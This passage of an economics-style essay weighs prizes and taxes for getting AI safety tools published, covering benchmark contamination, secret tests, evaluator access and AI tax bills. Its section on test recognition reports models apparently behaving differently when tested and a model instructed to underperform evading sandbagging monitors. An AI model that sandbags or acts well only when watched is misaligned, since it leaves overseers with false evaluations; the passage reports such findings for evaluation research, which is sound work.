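Paying the prize in instalments, as Tideman and Mecherikunnel suggest, would help a little, because the payments would shrink if the program stopped being useful. Suppose a developer is past the point where the prize covers the full value and earns 57 cents per extra dollar of benefit, as in the earlier example. If a $300,000 update preserved $2 million of benefit, the developer would receive $1.14 million and do the work. If it preserved only $500,000, the developer would receive $285,000 and let the program lapse, although the public would have gained $200,000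 on balance. The instalments also go to the original developer, so a volunteer who repaired the program would get nothing. A modest maintenance contract, open to anyone competent, would be a better way to pay for this work.

### Test questions wear out

Benchmark contamination happens when a test's questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. The model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. Developers collect training text from the web, which includes published test files as well as blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Collections of practice questions can contain near copies. Some developers add test questions on purpose to get a better score. Filters that remove exact matches still miss paraphrases and translations.

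*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much training on leaked tests can raise a model's scores. It compared three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on six tests. The first copy, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5%. The second, trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six tests, averaged 53.3%. The third, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. A few thousand leaked examples therefore raised the average score more than half as much as an eightyfold increase in clean data did, and the second copy outscored the third on two of the six tests.

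Leaks on this scale also occur in models that companies have released. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. The researchers showed each model some examples from a test and let it continue the text. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and zero, which suggests that a developer can keep most test questions out of the training data.

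Leaks are harder to look for in closed models, but there are signs of them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in missing parts of test questions that a reader couldn't work out from the rest. All three succeeded much more often on older public tests than on newly written problems. This doesn't prove that they had seen the older questions, because answer options sometimes follow a pattern that a model can guess.

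*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) is more reassuring. It compares how 47 publicly released models did on original and reworded questions. Contamination raised scores, but mostly for all the models together, so the ranking rarely changed.

A ranking of models helps a customer who wants the best one, but it is less useful for safety. If a company has promised to add safeguards once its model scores above 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, it needs to know the true score, which a ranking doesn't provide. Contamination, where test questions get into the training data, makes a model look more dangerous on a test of virology and safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. Making a model look safer is probably worse, because it could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. Most measurements of contamination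 come from tests of programming, science and mathematics, but safety questions can get into training data by the same routes.

Testers can't simply check for contamination afterwards and correct the score. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes a check that needs only a model's right and wrong answers. The tester rewords public questions, keeping the answer and reasoning the same, then looks for a drop in accuracy. A drop may mean only that the new versions are harder. If there is no drop, the model probably isn't relying on the exact wording, but it could still have learned the answers from the leaked test.

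### Keeping the questions secret

A held-out test keeps its questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* combined a secret test with public code. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system had answered a question correctly. The organisers ran the programs on recorded answers they had never released, and the top ten teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking.

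To test how well GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, OpenAI had AI models write the attacks. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had held back when producing training data. A good result on those prompts is better evidence that the model can resist new attacks.

Another approach is to ask about unpublished work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test built from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the chance that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The results could not have been scraped from the web. But 21 results is a small sample, and if the academics publish their work, later models can learn the answers.

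Outsiders can't check a secret test for wrong answers or badly worded questions. Testers can reduce this problem by describing their methods in the detail that STREAM asks for and by publishing retired questions. The labelled prompts that train a probe need less protection because they remain useful for training after publication, though nobody should then use the same prompts to measure how well a probe works.

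### Why a held-out test resembles a mineral deposit

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the information in a test score depends partly on the test's age and how widely its questions have spread. In a partly contaminated test, most of the remaining information comes from the few hard questions that haven't leaked. By contrast, an invention like Appert's method of preserving food works just as well after everyone knows it.

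Suppose a testing firm has 1,000 questions that cost $1,000 each to write. Each test of a model uses up 50 questions, because the company that runs the model can record them. The firm can therefore run 20 tests, each using up questions that would cost $50,000 to replace. If it published the whole set, everyone could use the questions for free, but the next generation of models might train on them all, which would make a $1 million collection nearly worthless as a test.

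Restricting access to the questions is therefore efficient, which makes them more like a mineral deposit than an invention. For a deposit that takes years to work, Tideman and Mecherikunnel propose paying the finder in instalments and charging whoever mines it for access and depletion. A government could similarly reward the people who wrote a test, place the questions with a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and charge $50,000 per use to pay for replacements. But the charge would give companies another reason to refuse the test, so the public should probably pay it unless the test is compulsory.

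The comparison with ore isn't exact, because two testers can use the same question without leaving less for each other, as long as it stays secret, while only one buyer can have a given ton of ore. Secrecy can run out, so the best arrangement is a custodian who lets many qualified testers use the questions under controlled conditions, rather than a single owner who keeps everyone else out.

### When a model recognises the test

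Even a secret question can give a misleading result if the model can tell it is being tested. The model may look safer than it is by behaving well only during tests, or less capable than it is by deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills.

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) describes this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research, one of the outside groups that tested the model, found low rates of deception but couldn't rule out that this was partly because the model knew it was being tested. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called this awareness an "urgent sign" that its tests needed to be more realistic.

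Counting how often a model mentions a test can understate how often it recognizes one. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model did better than its predecessor on a measure of such remarks. Other analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

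OpenAI's recent models have the same problem. In September 2026, the company warned that finding no failures in its tests of GPT-6 Astra didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings, and that readers should take the model's awareness of tests into account. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform in tests without getting caught, it could evade even monitors built to detect this. The experiment doesn't show whether Astra would deliberately underperform without being told to.

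OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, infers from this that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't establish the "always" in this forecast, but successive results point in the same direction.

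Publishing a test may help future models recognise tests by giving them more examples. Keeping it secret may not help much, because a model can notice that a scenario is artificial even if it has never seen it before. A custodian can keep the answers to a virology question secret more easily than it can make a simulated office convincing. As models get better at recognising tests, tools that examine their activations or their behaviour during training become more useful, but these tools require much more access to the model than a list of questions does.

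### Components that fit only one model

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in a form that people may be able to interpret. Its designers assumed that a single activation can mix several ideas. The network might take a list of 4,000 activations and turn it into a list of 64,000 features, nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that aren't zero. In a common version,

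f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

Here x is the list of activations, f is the list of features and x̂ is the rebuilt list of activations. E, D, b and c contain numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the features).

The first term is large when the network rebuilds the activations badly. The second is large when it uses many features or very strong ones, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly. If nearly all of these texts are about viruses, the researchers might label the feature "viruses" and check whether it activates when the model answers a question.

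As with a probe, the learned numbers work only with the model that supplied the activations. In an unrelated model, the twelfth activation in the list means something else, and the list may have a different length. The network may still work on a lightly retrained version of the same model, but researchers would have to test it.

A sparse autoencoder is non-rival, meaning one person's use doesn't limit another's, so anyone with the model it was trained on should be free to use it. Outsiders can use the many in Gemma Scope 2 because they can download Gemma 3. If Google published one for Gemini, outsiders might learn something from a list of its features, but they couldn't use it to investigate a suspicious answer without Gemini's activations.

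The size of a prize should depend on how many people can use the tool. Suppose 500 laboratories would each gain $20,000 from a set of sparse autoencoders for a model they can download. Publishing that set would be worth $10 million to them in total, but an equally good set for a closed model would be worth almost nothing to them unless the company also let them run it on the model's activations. A government that paid the same prize for both would waste most of the second payment. Even the first set loses much of its value when people move on to a newer model, so the prize should reflect the few years, or perhaps months, that people will use it.

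### Should everyone have the weights?

Weights are non-rival and cost almost nothing to copy, but running a model is expensive. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on how to verify claims about AI systems, reports that the weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes of memory. If a chip has 200 gigabytes of memory, a model of 2 terabytes needs ten chips just to hold its weights. While one laboratory is using those chips, another has to wait or buy its own. The chips count as capital in the scheme, since Tideman and Mecherikunnel define capital as valuable physical things that people have produced, and the scheme would not tax them.

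The evidence on contamination makes a good case for open weights, which anyone may download. Researchers found ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproducing test questions because they could run the base model themselves. The study of 47 models also relied on public releases, and the experiment with leaked tests needed a model that outsiders could retrain. *CleanScore* points out that most other methods of detecting contamination require access that ordinary customers of a closed model don't have, such as access to the model's internals or the probabilities it assigns to possible words.

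Open weights also let researchers publish embarrassing results without a company's permission, and let others repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model. Small companies can adapt an open model without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or withdraw the model. The main limitation for safety research is that findings from a small open model may not hold for a larger closed one.

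The argument against releasing weights is that misuse may harm other people. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer can't recall the copies or switch them off. In early 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it might help people carry out cyberattacks. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the company had reported that Mythos found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

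Whether a developer should release a model's weights or restrict access depends on how dangerous the model is. Suppose releasing the weights of a very capable model would bring $50 million of benefit but carry a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the developer shouldn't release them. If the developer instead ran the model for approved users on its own computers, the benefit might fall to $30 million and the chance of the damage to 0.1%. The expected damage would then be $10 million, leaving the public $20 million better off. For a weaker model, suppose the benefits are the same but both chances of damage are a tenth as large. Releasing the weights would then leave the public $40 million better off, compared with $29 million for the restricted service, so the developer should release them.

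Nobody can estimate these probabilities well. That is a reason to be careful with the most capable models, because a developer can delay releasing the weights and still release them later, but can't undo a release.

When there is a good reason to limit an activity, Tideman and Mecherikunnel would generally let anyone do it for a price equal to the cost that each extra use imposes on society. A developer could do something similar with a service it runs on its own computers, since it can monitor users and cut them off. It can't set such a price for downloaded weights, because it won't know what the buyer will do with them.

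How to classify a model's weights therefore depends on whether the model is safe to release. If it is, the weights resemble an invention, and free access is best. Restricting access to an unsafe model is efficient because release would be dangerous, whereas access to crops or ore is restricted because one person's use leaves less for others. A company that keeps valuable weights to itself may also earn far more than a normal return on its investment. The scheme would then treat the company as an unregulated natural monopoly and tax its excess value, but the tax would not help outsiders study the model.

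### Access for evaluators

Between a free download and an ordinary chatbot account there are many intermediate forms of access. A company can let an evaluator:

- send prompts with some of the safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did for SecureBio;
- read the model's activations, or retrain it, on the company's own computers;
- examine earlier versions of the model saved during training, called checkpoints;
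- read internal documents and question the staff.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. AVERI, an auditing organisation launched in January 2026 by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has tried to make such standards more precise. According to MINT Research, AVERI sets out four levels of assurance in its framework and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

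Checkpoints from earlier in training could help evaluators study models that recognise tests, because a finished model may hide behaviour that earlier versions showed. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, says evaluators want to see both checkpoints and the logs of a company's tests. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, said they could compare checkpoints to find out when a worrying behaviour began. They could also read the logs to check whether the company's public account was accurate.

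Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, goes further than most of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Only a few groups can have this sort of access, since it takes up staff time and computing power and each additional person adds a security risk. The groups' published conclusions are non-rival, however, so the public can benefit from an audit without having the access needed to repeat it.

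An evaluator with a held-out test also has secrets to protect. If it sends the questions to the company, they may leak, but the company won't hand over its weights for the evaluator to test elsewhere. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of the non-profit OpenMined discussed audits in which neither side has to show the other its secrets. One way is to run the test inside a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts what it is working on and produces evidence of which program and model it has loaded, and the two sides agree beforehand that only the scores may leave.

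*AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this technology requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, and that current designs offer limited protection against physical tampering and are usually impractical for models whose weights fill several terabytes. Another method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret data. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, though the gap has narrowed in the past two years. If either method becomes practical, it could also show that the model a company offers to customers is the one that evaluators tested.

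### Matching the parts to the scheme

The table gives the closest category for each part. Ideas and code fit their categories well, while test questions and weights fit much more loosely.

| Part | Non-rival? | Does disclosure destroy its value? | What else does a user need? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Yes | Rarely, except for details of a monitor in use | Skilled staff and a model to apply it to | Intellectual property |
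| Code | Yes | Rarely, with the same exception | Maintenance and computing power | Intellectual property |
| Test questions and answers | Yes, while they stay secret | Yes, once models can train on them | Access to the model and a way to mark its answers | Mineral deposit |
| Components trained for one model | Yes | Usually not, unless one serves as a live monitor | That model's weights or activations | Intellectual property with a short life |
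| Access to model weights | The weights are, but the computing power isn't | Not to users, but release can cause harm that nobody can undo | Chips, electricity and engineers | Intellectual property if release is safe; otherwise, part of an unregulated natural monopoly |

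## Would a prize or a tax persuade a developer to publish?

Abolishing patents wouldn't lead developers to publish the safety tools they keep secret. It might even reduce disclosure of the few tools they do patent, because developers would no longer have to describe them in an application.

Tideman and Mecherikunnel don't require an inventor to publish before collecting a prize. Their prize depends on how much people use the invention, so a firm could collect it by selling a monitoring service to thousands of customers without telling them how it works. To get the tool published, the government would need a release condition, a rule that it pays the prize only if the developer publishes the tool on stated terms.

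### When publishing pays

Suppose a developer has finished a tool and the government offers a prize for publishing it. The decision depends on four quantities:

- P is the prize.
- B is the exclusive value, meaning what the developer gains by keeping the tool to itself, minus any reputation it would gain by publishing.
- c is the cost of release, which includes tidying the code, writing instructions and checking that nothing in the release would help attackers.
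- τ is the share of the exclusive value that the government taxes away.

A developer that keeps the tool secret is left with (1 − τ)B, and one that publishes is left with P − c. It should therefore publish if

P ≥ (1 − τ)B + c.

A tax can't replace the prize. If P is zero and both B and c are positive, the developer does better by keeping the tool, however high the tax, because publishing costs money and earns nothing. The tax only reduces the prize that the government must offer.

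For a university group, B may be negative. Suppose an exclusive licence for a new probe would earn the group $100,000, but publishing it would bring grants and jobs worth $250,000. B is then −$150,000. If preparing the release costs $200,000, a prize of $50,000 is enough to persuade the group to publish. The tax makes no difference, because a university has no shareholders and no market value to tax.

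A firm that sells safety tools has much more to lose. If it has only one product, B may be nearly the whole value of the business. It could keep some of that value by charging for support after publishing the code, but its competitors could sell support for the same code.

For a frontier AI company, one that builds the most advanced models, B depends on how much of a lead the tool gives it over rivals, and could be far more than anyone would pay for the tool. For an auditing tool like Petri, which Anthropic gave away, B was probably small or negative. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests limiting some alignment prizes to people outside frontier companies, arguing that independent, academic and non-profit researchers care more about cash. That would direct the money to people who need little persuading to publish, and wouldn't get companies to release the tools they most want to keep.

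### How a tax changes the price

This example uses invented numbers and doesn't come from Tideman and Mecherikunnel. A tool has an exclusive value of $45 million and would cost $2 million to release. Developing it cost $30 million, including failed attempts. Without a tax, the developer will publish for a prize of $47 million.

Suppose the government taxes the developer as an unregulated natural monopoly, taking 10/11 of the developer's value above its owners' net investment. The smallest prize that would persuade the developer to publish then depends on what else it owns.

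| | No tax | Tax on a company with much other taxed value | Tax on a firm with only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value kept through secrecy | $45.0m | $4.1m | $31.4m |
| Cost of release | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| Smallest prize for publication | $47.0m | $6.1m | $33.4m |
| Tax revenue lost through publication | None | $40.9m | $13.6m |
| Total cost to the government | $47.0m | $47.0m | $47.0m |

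The large company has enough other excess value to deduct the $30 million whether or not it publishes. Secrecy therefore adds $45 million to its taxed amount, and it keeps one eleventh of that. If the small firm keeps the tool secret, it pays tax on only $15 million after the deduction, so it retains $31.4 million of the tool's value. The deduction is useless to the small firm if it publishes, because it then has nothing to tax. Refunding the unused deduction would lower the small firm's prize to $6.1 million, the same as the large company's, but would cost the government $27.3 million.

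The tax doesn't make publication cheaper for the public, as the last row of the table shows. The government pays the large company $41 million less in prize money but gives up the $41 million in tax it would have collected on a secret tool.

The main advantage of the tax is that officials need to know less about B. Suppose they know only that a tool's exclusive value is between $20 million and $70 million. Without the tax, the necessary prize could be from $22 million to $72 million. With it, the range for a large company is $3.8 million to $8.4 million, so an offer of $9 million would be enough in every case and waste little. Officials would still have to check that the tool was worth publishing, because the same offer could lead a company to give up a $70 million advantage for only $5 million of benefit to outsiders.

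The offer also needs a deadline. Suppose the $45 million came in evenly over one year, or $3.75 million a month. If a $47 million prize stayed open indefinitely, an untaxed company would lose only about $235,000 in interest for each month it waited, so it would keep the tool secret for the year, then publish it and collect the prize when the tool was nearly obsolete.

### What the tax has to leave alone

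If the government taxed the tool's full value, the developer would keep $4.1 million of the $45 million. Nobody would spend $30 million on development for that. With the deduction, the developer pays tax only on the $15 million gain and keeps about $1.4 million of it. In general, if I is the money invested, the developer's profit after tax is

(B − I) / 11.

This is positive whenever B is greater than I, so a tool that was worth building before the tax is still worth building after it. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek (2026) makes a similar distinction between final services and productive capital investment for AI taxes in general.

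The deduction doesn't help a founder who works unpaid for two years and has no receipts, or a firm that fails and has no excess value from which to deduct its losses. Tideman and Mecherikunnel would compensate founders with a separate prize, but that prize could make publication more expensive because it rises with the company's excess value, and a secret tool adds to that value. If the government paid the 57 cents per dollar used in earlier examples, and were still calculating the founder's prize when the company finished the tool, keeping the tool secret would add about $26 million to the prize. A founder who controlled the large company would then want $32 million to publish instead of $6 million. The government could prevent this by fixing the founder's prize before the company develops the tool.

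The government also has to exempt the publication prize from the tax. If it counted the prize as part of the company's excess value, the company would keep only one dollar in eleven. To keep $6.1 million, it would need a prize of $67 million, which is more than the $47 million it would accept without the tax. The simplest exemption is to add the prize to the company's net investment, as if the owners had invested the money.

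### Are AI companies natural monopolies?

Economists usually call a market a natural monopoly if one company can supply it more cheaply than several could, as with a town's water supply. Tideman and Mecherikunnel apply the term more loosely, to any unregulated company worth more than its net investment.

The biggest AI developers may well pass that test. OpenAI and Anthropic could soon be worth trillions of dollars, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), and investors have probably put in far less than that.

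A high share price is weak evidence of monopoly. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A company with a secure monopoly wouldn't need that insurance.

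Investors may be too optimistic. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes American share prices in August 2026 as historically high relative to earnings, and notes that booms in canals, railways and the internet often ended in a crash. It also reports that eight technology companies make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. That shows how much investors depend on a few companies, but not that those companies lack competitors.

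The test can also misclassify luck as monopoly. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI start-ups. Nine fail and the tenth is worth $10 billion, so the investors as a group break even. The survivor still has $9 billion of excess value, and the tax would take about $8.2 billion of it. Investors would not fund another ten start-ups unless the founder's prize made up the loss and they received a share of the prize.

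AI companies therefore seem to fit the scheme's definition, but there isn't good evidence that they are monopolies. Their tax status could also change quickly. If a crash reduced a company's market value below its net investment, the company would owe no tax, and the prize needed for the tool in the example would return to $47 million.

### Would the tax work in practice?

Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion before the tax and its owners have invested $200 billion. Once investors expected the tax, the company's market value would fall to about $455 billion. It would owe 5% a month on the amount above $200 billion, or nearly $13 billion a month. An unprofitable company could pay that only by borrowing or selling shares.

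The company's existing shareholders would lose about $2.5 trillion, so moving abroad would be worthwhile at almost any cost. Large technology companies already use accounting methods that make their profits appear in low-tax countries, a practice that *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) criticizes. A tax on the company's total market value is harder to avoid this way, but it gives the company a stronger reason to move its headquarters.

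California's proposed one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion gives some idea of how people respond to a tax. Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, reports that six of the state's 214 billionaires had reportedly left in time to avoid it. These six were less than 3% of the group, but they would have paid $27 billion. Those who leave may be the ones who would have paid the most, and the same could easily be true of AI companies.

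Voters rejected the Prop 40 billionaire tax in November 2026, after opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (LAist, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million to a group campaigning against it (Backus, *California Prop 40 results*, 2026). The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. Tideman and Mecherikunnel propose a tax of 5% a month, though on excess value instead of total wealth. Companies would have good reason to doubt that such a tax would last.

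Those doubts would raise the amount a developer would want for publishing. If the large company in the example thought the tax had a 50% chance of surviving, it would expect to lose 5/11 of the tool's exclusive value instead of 10/11. It would then want about $26.5 million to publish.

Valuing the company would cause other problems. Walczak argued in *The Proposed California Wealth Tax Is Far Higher than 5 Percent* that the design of California's tax could have pushed the real rate far above 5% and caused some founders to lose control of their companies. Under Tideman and Mecherikunnel's rule on takeover bids, a rival could raise a listed company's tax bill by making a high bid that it expected the owners to refuse.

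The government wouldn't have to value each tool separately, because a useful secret should raise the value of the whole company. But $45 million is only 0.0015% of $3 trillion, and investors can't price a secret they don't know about. The tax would apply only once the tool had raised investors' profit expectations.

By then a safety tool might be obsolete. The figure of 10/11 applies to an asset that earns money forever. If the tool's exclusive value came in evenly over one year, a tax of 5% a month on the remaining value would take only about a quarter of the total, because that value would soon run out. The large company would then want about $36 million to publish.

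Tideman and Mecherikunnel's definition of net investment might make up for this, because it subtracts dividends. Profits from the tool would stay in the company's taxable value after being paid out, even once the tool was obsolete. The government would then tax the same profits every month. After about 20 months it would have collected as much as the tool had earned, so the scheme would need a rule for when to stop taxing those profits.

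### Letting the owner name a price

A different tax avoids the need for official valuations. In *Ownership of the Means of Production*, Weyl and Zhang (2016) propose that owners of certain assets state their own price, pay a percentage of it in tax and sell to anyone who offers that price. Naming a lower price reduces the tax but increases the risk of losing the asset. The idea goes back to the economist Arnold Harberger in 1965. Weyl and Zhang credit Tideman with showing in 1969 that such a tax makes a sale more likely.

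Suppose the owner of the $45 million tool faces one possible buyer, whose valuation could be anywhere from zero to $100 million with equal probability. At a price of p million dollars, the chance of a sale is 1 − p/100. With a tax rate of τ on the stated price, the owner chooses p to maximise

p(1 − p/100) + 45(p/100) − τp.

The owner's best price, in millions of dollars, is 72.5 − 50τ. With no tax, the owner asks for $72.5 million and has a 27.5% chance of selling. With a 20% tax, the price falls to $62.5 million and the chance rises to 37.5%. With a 55% tax, the owner asks for $45 million, its true valuation, and the chance of a sale is also 55%. Weyl and Zhang prove that, in general, owners state their true valuation when the tax rate equals the probability of a sale.

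But the tax discourages investment, because an owner who improves the asset has to state a higher price and pay more tax. Under a 20% tax, the owner stops investing once adding a dollar of value costs 80 cents, although any cost below a dollar would be worthwhile. Weyl and Zhang therefore recommend much lower rates. They estimate that about 2.5% a year would be close to ideal and would raise the value people get from the assets by about 4%.

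They have in mind natural resources such as oilfields, fishing rights and radio frequencies. Moving a fishing licence to the company that can use it best is useful because others can't use it at the same time. But every company could use a probe's formula at once, and someone who had just paid $62.5 million for it would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

The government could buy the tool and publish it. That would resemble Kremer's patent buyout, except that the owner, rather than an auction, would set the price. But the government would have to know that the tool existed, and an owner could avoid the tax by never registering the tool.

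### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

Ramzanali lists 34 ways to tax AI, from levies on data centres' electricity to a windfall profits tax, without recommending any one of them. The aims include raising revenue, discouraging layoffs and limiting the power of large companies, but not getting companies to publish safety tools.

The proposal closest in scale to Tideman and Mecherikunnel's is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time 50% tax, which the largest AI companies would pay in their own stock. A public fund would hold the shares. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that the tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from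 AI, and that they would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other business.

Payment in stock solves the cash problem, since even an unprofitable company can issue shares. But it wouldn't reduce the prize needed to persuade a company to publish. The public fund would own half of the $45 million gain if the company in the example kept its tool secret, and half of the prize if it published. A company trying to maximise its total value would therefore still want $47 million. The tax would lower that figure only if it applied to secrecy but not to the prize.

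The fund's votes could matter more than its money. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use its voting rights to block decisions that harm the public. It could also press a company to publish safety tools free of charge, but doing so would reduce the fund's income. Axios notes that President Trump preferred voluntary stakes, and that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company (worth $60 billion) would give the government a reason to help that company grow. Leddy quotes a similar warning from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. The same conflict would arise under Tideman and Mecherikunnel's tax, since the treasury would collect most of the value of every secret.

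The Congressional Research Service also says companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill under the Constitution. The Center Square, a news service, reported that critics predicted the bill would drive AI companies offshore, although it has rules that treat some foreign companies as American.

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act is narrower. It would tax AI tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that models process. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the money would pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. One of the bill's sponsors, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, says it would tax certain uses of AI, especially those that lead to job cuts.

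Wamhoff and colleagues doubt that tokens are a good thing to tax, because each company defines its own and the same prompt can produce different numbers of tokens in different models. A token tax also wouldn't reduce the gain from keeping a tool secret. If it applied to all use of AI, it would make some safety work more expensive, since a company that used a second language model to monitor the first would pay tax on both. Activation probes wouldn't add to the tax because they don't process extra tokens.

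Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a tax on new data centres to help the communities and workers they affect. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what they want a tax to achieve. If one aim is to get safety tools published, an ordinary tax on corporate profits or a windfall profits tax would do little at present, because companies that make no profit would pay neither. The tax on excess value would reach those companies, but it would be far harder to pass.

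### Secrecy before the award

A prize can lead a developer to publish a finished tool but also make the research behind it more secretive. Delaney warns that people competing for a prize have less reason to share early results, failed approaches and useful software. Teams then waste effort duplicating each other's intermediate steps.

A larger prize gives teams more reason to keep partial results secret. Suppose five teams are equally likely to win the $47 million prize, which would leave the winner $45 million after paying for the release. One team finds a partial result that would save each of the other four $1 million of work. If sharing it would reduce the team's own chance of winning from 20% to 15%, the team would lose $2.25 million on average. Sharing would be worthwhile overall because the other teams would save $4 million in total, but the team that found the result would keep it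 secret.

Delaney would pay smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures if the teams share what they found. In this example, such a prize would have to be at least $2.25 million, plus the cost of writing up the result. If a tax had reduced the final prize to about $6 million, the team would lose only about $200,000 by sharing, so a much smaller payment would be enough.

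## How could a government judge what a safety tool is worth?

A government that pays $47 million for a safety tool, as in the earlier example, needs good reason to think the public will gain more than that from it. Tideman and Mecherikunnel would estimate the benefit by multiplying the number of uses by the average benefit per use, and would pay in instalments. They would count downloads and printed copies for music and writing, patients for drugs, and copies sold for other inventions.

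They also propose standard costs, since nobody can check how many hours a creative project took. Ordinary prose would count as costing $1 a word, children's prose $2, poetry $5, and music $1 a beat. A similar rate for software, such as $10 a line, would work badly because a long, clumsy program would qualify for a larger prize than a short one that did the same job. AI can now write the extra lines for almost nothing.

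### Harm that did not happen

Suppose 2,000 companies use a monitor and officials estimate that it benefits each one by an average of $25,000 a year, for a total of $50 million. The developer may have faked some of the uses, as Chari and colleagues' work on manipulated evidence would lead us to expect, but auditors could try to confirm that the 2,000 companies use the monitor. The $25,000 is much harder to check, because it is an estimate of harm that did not happen.

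That figure would be right if, for example, the monitor halved a 1% yearly chance of an incident that does $10 billion of damage. Suppose five years then pass without an incident. The chance of this is 97.5% if the monitor works and 95.1% if it does nothing. After five years of payments, officials who started out giving the monitor a 50% chance of working should raise that only to 50.6%.

Counting works better for harms that happen often. If the monitor is meant to stop fraud, officials could give it to 500 companies chosen at random and compare them with 500 others. If the companies with the monitor had 25 successful frauds and the others had 50, that would be fairly good evidence that it works. But officials can't run that experiment for the disasters that worry safety researchers most, because those may never happen.

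### Working down from a total budget

Jones's estimate of how much society should spend on reducing AI risk, which averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, helps with one part of this problem, converting a reduction in risk into money. Jones values a life at $10 million, so a tool that lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the United States. A tool that lowers the risk by one in a billion is worth $3.4 million. But Jones had to assume how much risk the spending would remove, and nobody knows that number for a single tool.

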